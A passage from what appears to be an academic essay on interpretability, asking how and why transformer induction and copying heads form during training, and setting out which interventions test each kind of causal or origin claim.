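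An attention head resembles an exaptation if it first formed because copying lowered the loss and later became useful for something else. Tests on the finished network could show what the head does now, but would be misleading about how it began. To find out why training kept the head, an experimenter would have to change the reward for its later role after the head had formed.

The Hapax model is some evidence against the stronger claim that heads must go through a normal copying stage. Function-vector heads and concept heads still developed in it and remained important for learning from examples. Concept heads, which Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, copy whole words or meanings, whereas ordinary induction heads copy single tokens. When Feucht and colleagues ablated ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have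 repeated word for word. A weaker form of matching could still have helped function-vector and concept heads form in the Hapax model.

Roles can also move between heads. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, changing the training text altered each head's induction score by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, so someone who tracked only that head would have misjudged how copying changed in the network. Claims about why training produced a copying head therefore need evidence from all the heads that could have become one.

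### Removing a head and continuing training

An experimenter could test Hempel's self-regulation hypothesis by removing a fully formed induction head and checking whether further training restored copying within stated limits. None of the training-time experiments on attention heads described above removed a fully formed head and then continued training. Singh and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they disabled heads from the start of training, before the network had anything to recover. Their result makes recovery plausible, because any of the eight heads could learn the task. Engineers who compress networks often remove components and then train what is left, but they usually check whether overall accuracy recovers rather than which component has taken over a particular job.

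A network may fail to recover a missing component even though it would still be useful. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention during training. When they stopped early enough, it developed and the model did well. When they continued past the point at which the alternative strategy appeared, the model did worse and syntactic attention remained blocked long afterwards. Removing an induction head late in training might likewise give a different result from removing it early.

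Even successful recovery would not explain why one mechanism formed rather than an equivalent one. Wang and Murfet studied this question with networks that judged whether strings of brackets were properly nested. A network could learn the nesting rule or just check that there were as many opening as closing brackets. The two rules agreed on every training string, so either gave perfect results. Most networks learned to count, but some learned the nesting rule.

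Wang and Murfet then added strings that both rules classified the same way. They trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. The average accuracy was 31 per cent with the original data. Adding strings that were almost nested reduced it to 0.4 per cent, as every network learned to count. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of each bracket raised it to 49.7 per cent.

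They explain this by how far a network's weights can vary around each solution without raising the loss, since training may favour solutions that allow more variation. The explanation is only partly confirmed, because the second set of strings made the nesting rule easier to maintain, whereas they had predicted it would make counting harder. But both rules had the same benefit on the training data, so the experiment does show that a benefit can explain why a network has some mechanism for a task without explaining why it has that particular one.

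### Matching the test to the claim

The table shows which intervention tests each kind of claim about a head or the network containing it, and what would count against the claim.

| Claim | Intervention | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The head copies | Change which token it attends to in a finished network | Its output does not favour the new token |
| The head contributes copying to a capacity | Ablate it while holding possible backups at their usual output | The capacity is unaffected |
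| Training produced the head because it copies | Withhold the reward for copying from the start, with a random control | The head forms as usual |
| Training keeps the head because it copies | Withhold the reward after the head has formed | The head remains just as strong after long further training with weight decay |
| The head is a by-product of something else | Withhold the reward for copying but leave the other thing in place | The head does not form |
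| A capacity needs the head in order to develop | Hold the head at zero throughout training | The capacity develops normally |
| The network restores copying if it loses the head | Remove the head after it has formed and continue training | Copying does not return within the stated limits |
| The training objective, rather than the text, explains a behaviour | Train on the same text with a different loss | The behaviour stays the same |

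To test a claim about one particular head, an experimenter must also be able to recognise the same head in the new run. Starting both runs from the same weights helps, but roles can still move between heads, so it is often easier to test why a network contains a copier than why a particular head became one. Training runs also vary by chance, so comparing one run with the change to one without it gives weak evidence unless the difference is very large.

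### What a finished network can hide

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* argues that explanations drawn only from a finished model can mislead. A pattern in the model may contribute nothing and be only a side effect of training. A component may look essential under ablation only because other components have become entangled with it. Even a component that the finished model needs may not have been necessary for learning.

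Their own results give a reason for doubt. When they trained BERT from different random starts, the models with more syntactic attention were not reliably better at grammar. They had to intervene during training to show that suppressing the pattern altogether did matter.

The argument is right about claims of origin, but it weakens causal-role claims less, since a component's entanglement with others is part of how the finished network works. In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) similarly distinguish explaining how a trait works from explaining why it exists, though they discuss learning algorithms that spread from one research paper to another.

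The matching heads in the Hapax model need both kinds of explanation. Their attention alone would suggest that they copy, but measuring their output shows that most of the strongest ones do the opposite. These measurements are enough to correct the description of what the heads do now. Explaining why a network would contain heads that find a repeated phrase and then suppress its continuation requires knowing that its training penalised copying.
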